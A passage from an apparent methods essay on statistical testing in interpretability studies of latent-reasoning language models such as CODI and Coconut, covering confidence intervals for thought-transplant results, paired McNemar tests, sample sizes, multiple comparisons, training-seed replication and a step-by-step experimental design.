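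The figure of 16 out of 33 changed answers is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 31% to 66%. That range is far above chance if the figure counts exact matches with the donor's answer, but it includes the 50% expected by chance if the figure counts cases in which that answer became more probable. Narrowing the interval to ±10 points would take about 96 changed answers, or about 3,840 transplants at a flip rate of 2.5%. Experimenters can reach that number more easily by reusing each recipient with several donors, but the repeats are not independent, so they should calculate the interval by resampling whole recipients.

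### When is a gain of 1.8 points convincing?

The largest GSM8K gain from the directional edits of Chang and colleagues was 1.8 points, or 24 questions net out of 1,319. Treating the runs before and after the edit as two separate samples would give a margin of almost ±4 points. Because both runs use the same questions, a paired test is much more sensitive. McNemar's test, which Aswal and colleagues used, counts only the answers that changed between right and wrong:

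z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Here b is the number that became right and c the number that became wrong. If the edit has no systematic effect, each change is equally likely to be in either direction, and z falls between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time.

| Answers changed between right and wrong | b | c | z | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62 | 38 | 2.40 | 0.02 |
| 280 | 152 | 128 | 1.43 | 0.17 |

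The same gain is therefore convincing only in the first case. Changes from one wrong answer to another don't count in this test, so a flip rate cannot replace b and c.

Chang and colleagues report neither number, but their other results give some indication. The two directional edits produced twelve gains on GSM8K, from 0.4 to 1.8 points, with a standard deviation of 0.45. If 280 answers had changed each time, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. The observed value is closer to what 35 changes would produce. This comparison is rough because the twelve results share questions, but it suggests that the 1.8-point gain was not just luck and that most of the changes were from one wrong answer to another.

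The same reasoning gives the sample size for a new experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting a net gain g when a share q of answers changes between right and wrong, one needs about

N = 7.84 · q / g²

Detecting a gain of 1.8 points requires about 1,800 questions if q is 7.6% (100 out of 1,319), and about 5,100 if q is 21% (280 out of 1,319).

A paired test also assumes that each question counts once. Aswal and colleagues' counts for random directions fit the reported percentages only if they pooled three random draws per question. For CODI on GPT-2, one comparison has 2,139 changed outcomes from 1,319 problems. Pooling hardly matters for large effects but can determine whether a small one is significant. Deleting random directions from Coconut's thoughts lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, with 121 answers becoming wrong and 76 becoming right (p = 0.0017). If the three draws always agreed,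 counting each question once would give about 40 and 25, and a p-value of about 0.08.

The number of random directions sets a limit of its own. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes testing an explanation of a model against explanations obtained in the same way from B randomised models:

p = (1 + number of random results at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1)

The same formula applies to random directions. With n of them, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so five directions can't give a p-value below 1/6, or about 0.17, however large the real effect. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 directions, and reaching 0.01 takes at least 99.

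### Choices to make before seeing the results

An experimenter who tries six positions, five strengths and four measures has 120 results to choose from. If none of the edits has an effect, about six of those results will still pass a 5% significance test. Aswal and colleagues correct for the number of tests in each table, which raises the p-value for deleting Coconut's sensitive directions on Llama from 0.014 to 0.115. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that researchers also have no agreed way to judge whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or general, which makes it even easier to choose a favourable measure after seeing the results.

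The simplest remedy is to choose the position and strength on one set of questions and report results on another. Chang and colleagues describe doing this, but their validation accuracies for the unedited model and all five interventions match their test accuracies to the decimal. Accuracies on two different sets of questions would almost never match in all six cases, so they probably chose the settings on the test questions.

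Reporting only the best of several edit strengths can inflate a gain considerably. If five strengths have no real effect and each changes 100 answers, the best of five independent results will show a gain of 0.9 points on average. But Chang and colleagues kept the settings fixed for their other models and datasets, and all 46 of those comparisons for the directional edits were positive. Those results are much better evidence than the one tuned result, unless the gradient steps used the correct answers.

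Reports should also give the count for every class of outcome. For accuracy, the classes are right to wrong, wrong to right, wrong to a different wrong answer, and no change. For transplants, they are the four classes described earlier, with other numbers counted separately from text that contains no answer. Readers can calculate any of the usual measures from these counts, but can't recover the counts from a flip rate. A flip rate also hides whether a thought helps produce the correct answer or merely changes the answer, a distinction that Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos draw in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026).

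### Repeating the training

Even a perfect test on thousands of questions gives a result for only one trained model. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's CODI model on Llama-3.2-1B solved 56.0% of the GSM8K problems, while Aswal and colleagues' solved 44.6%. Sampling error is less than 3 points for each, so the 11.4-point gap must come mostly from differences in training. Conclusions about what the thoughts do may vary as much from one trained model to another.

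To support a claim about CODI in general, researchers should train several models from different random starts and treat each model as one observation. Suppose removing the thoughts lowers the accuracy of five models by 15, 22, 9, 18 and 11 points. The average drop is 15 points and the standard deviation is 5.2, so the 95% interval is 15 ± 2.78 · 5.2/√5, or 8.5 to 21.5 points. Training more models would narrow this interval much more than adding test questions.

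### A complete design

To learn what the thoughts of a CODI model on Llama-3.2-1B do in arithmetic, for example, a researcher could run the following tests in order, starting with the broadest ones, which need the least compute.

1. Write 2,500 problems from templates like the one about pails. Use 500 to choose settings and keep 2,000, from different templates, for the results. Give each problem a matched donor, a same-answer donor and an unrelated donor, and drop any whose predicted answers coincide.
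2. Train five CODI models from different random starts. For each, train a pause model and a model that learns from the written solutions but answers at once.
3. Put each question's own thoughts back into its run. If any answer changes, fix the software before going on.
4. Truncate at every k from 0 to 5, and compare full accuracy with that of both control models.
5. Transplant all six thoughts from each kind of donor, then in shuffled order, then replace them with random vectors of equal length. Repeat with the donor's keys and values copied at every layer.
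6. If the number of pails transfers, use the 500 problems to find the single thought that transfers it best, with the later thoughts recomputed and then frozen.
7. Turn that thought by 3°, 9° and 20° along the average difference between states for 7 pails and states for 11, and the same amounts in the opposite direction. Compare with 99 random directions at each angle.

The main measure in steps 5 to 7 is the share of answers that match the predicted mixture. A result counts if that share exceeds the highest control by at least 5 percentage points on average and the confidence interval for the difference across the five models excludes zero. With 2,000 problems and 10% of outcomes differing between two conditions, the margin of error within each model is about ±1.4 percentage points.

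The experimenter should write down what each possible result would mean before running the tests. In the table, the recipient has 11 pails of 5 litres and the matched donor has 7 pails of 8 litres.

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| CODI is no more accurate than the model that answers at once | The thoughts add no accuracy here, though they may still influence answers |
| CODI beats that model but not the pause model | Extra positions can explain the gain without feedback |
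| The matched transplant gives 35 | The thoughts carry the number of pails, and the model uses it |
| It gives 56 | The thoughts carry the finished answer, or both numbers needed to compute it |
| It gives 55, and so does every other donor, but random vectors break the answer | The model needs ordinary thoughts, but not ones about this problem |
| Most answers fit no prediction, whatever the donor | The transplant disrupts the run |
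| The directional edit gives 35 with 5-litre pails and 56 with 8-litre pails | The edit changes the number of pails before the multiplication |
| The edit gives 35 in both cases | The edit pushes the model toward a particular answer |
| Random directions do equally well | The position is sensitive to any disturbance |

The five models may respond differently to the transplant. If three answer 35 and two keep answering 55, the same training can produce both models that use their thoughts and models that don't, and an average over all five would describe neither.
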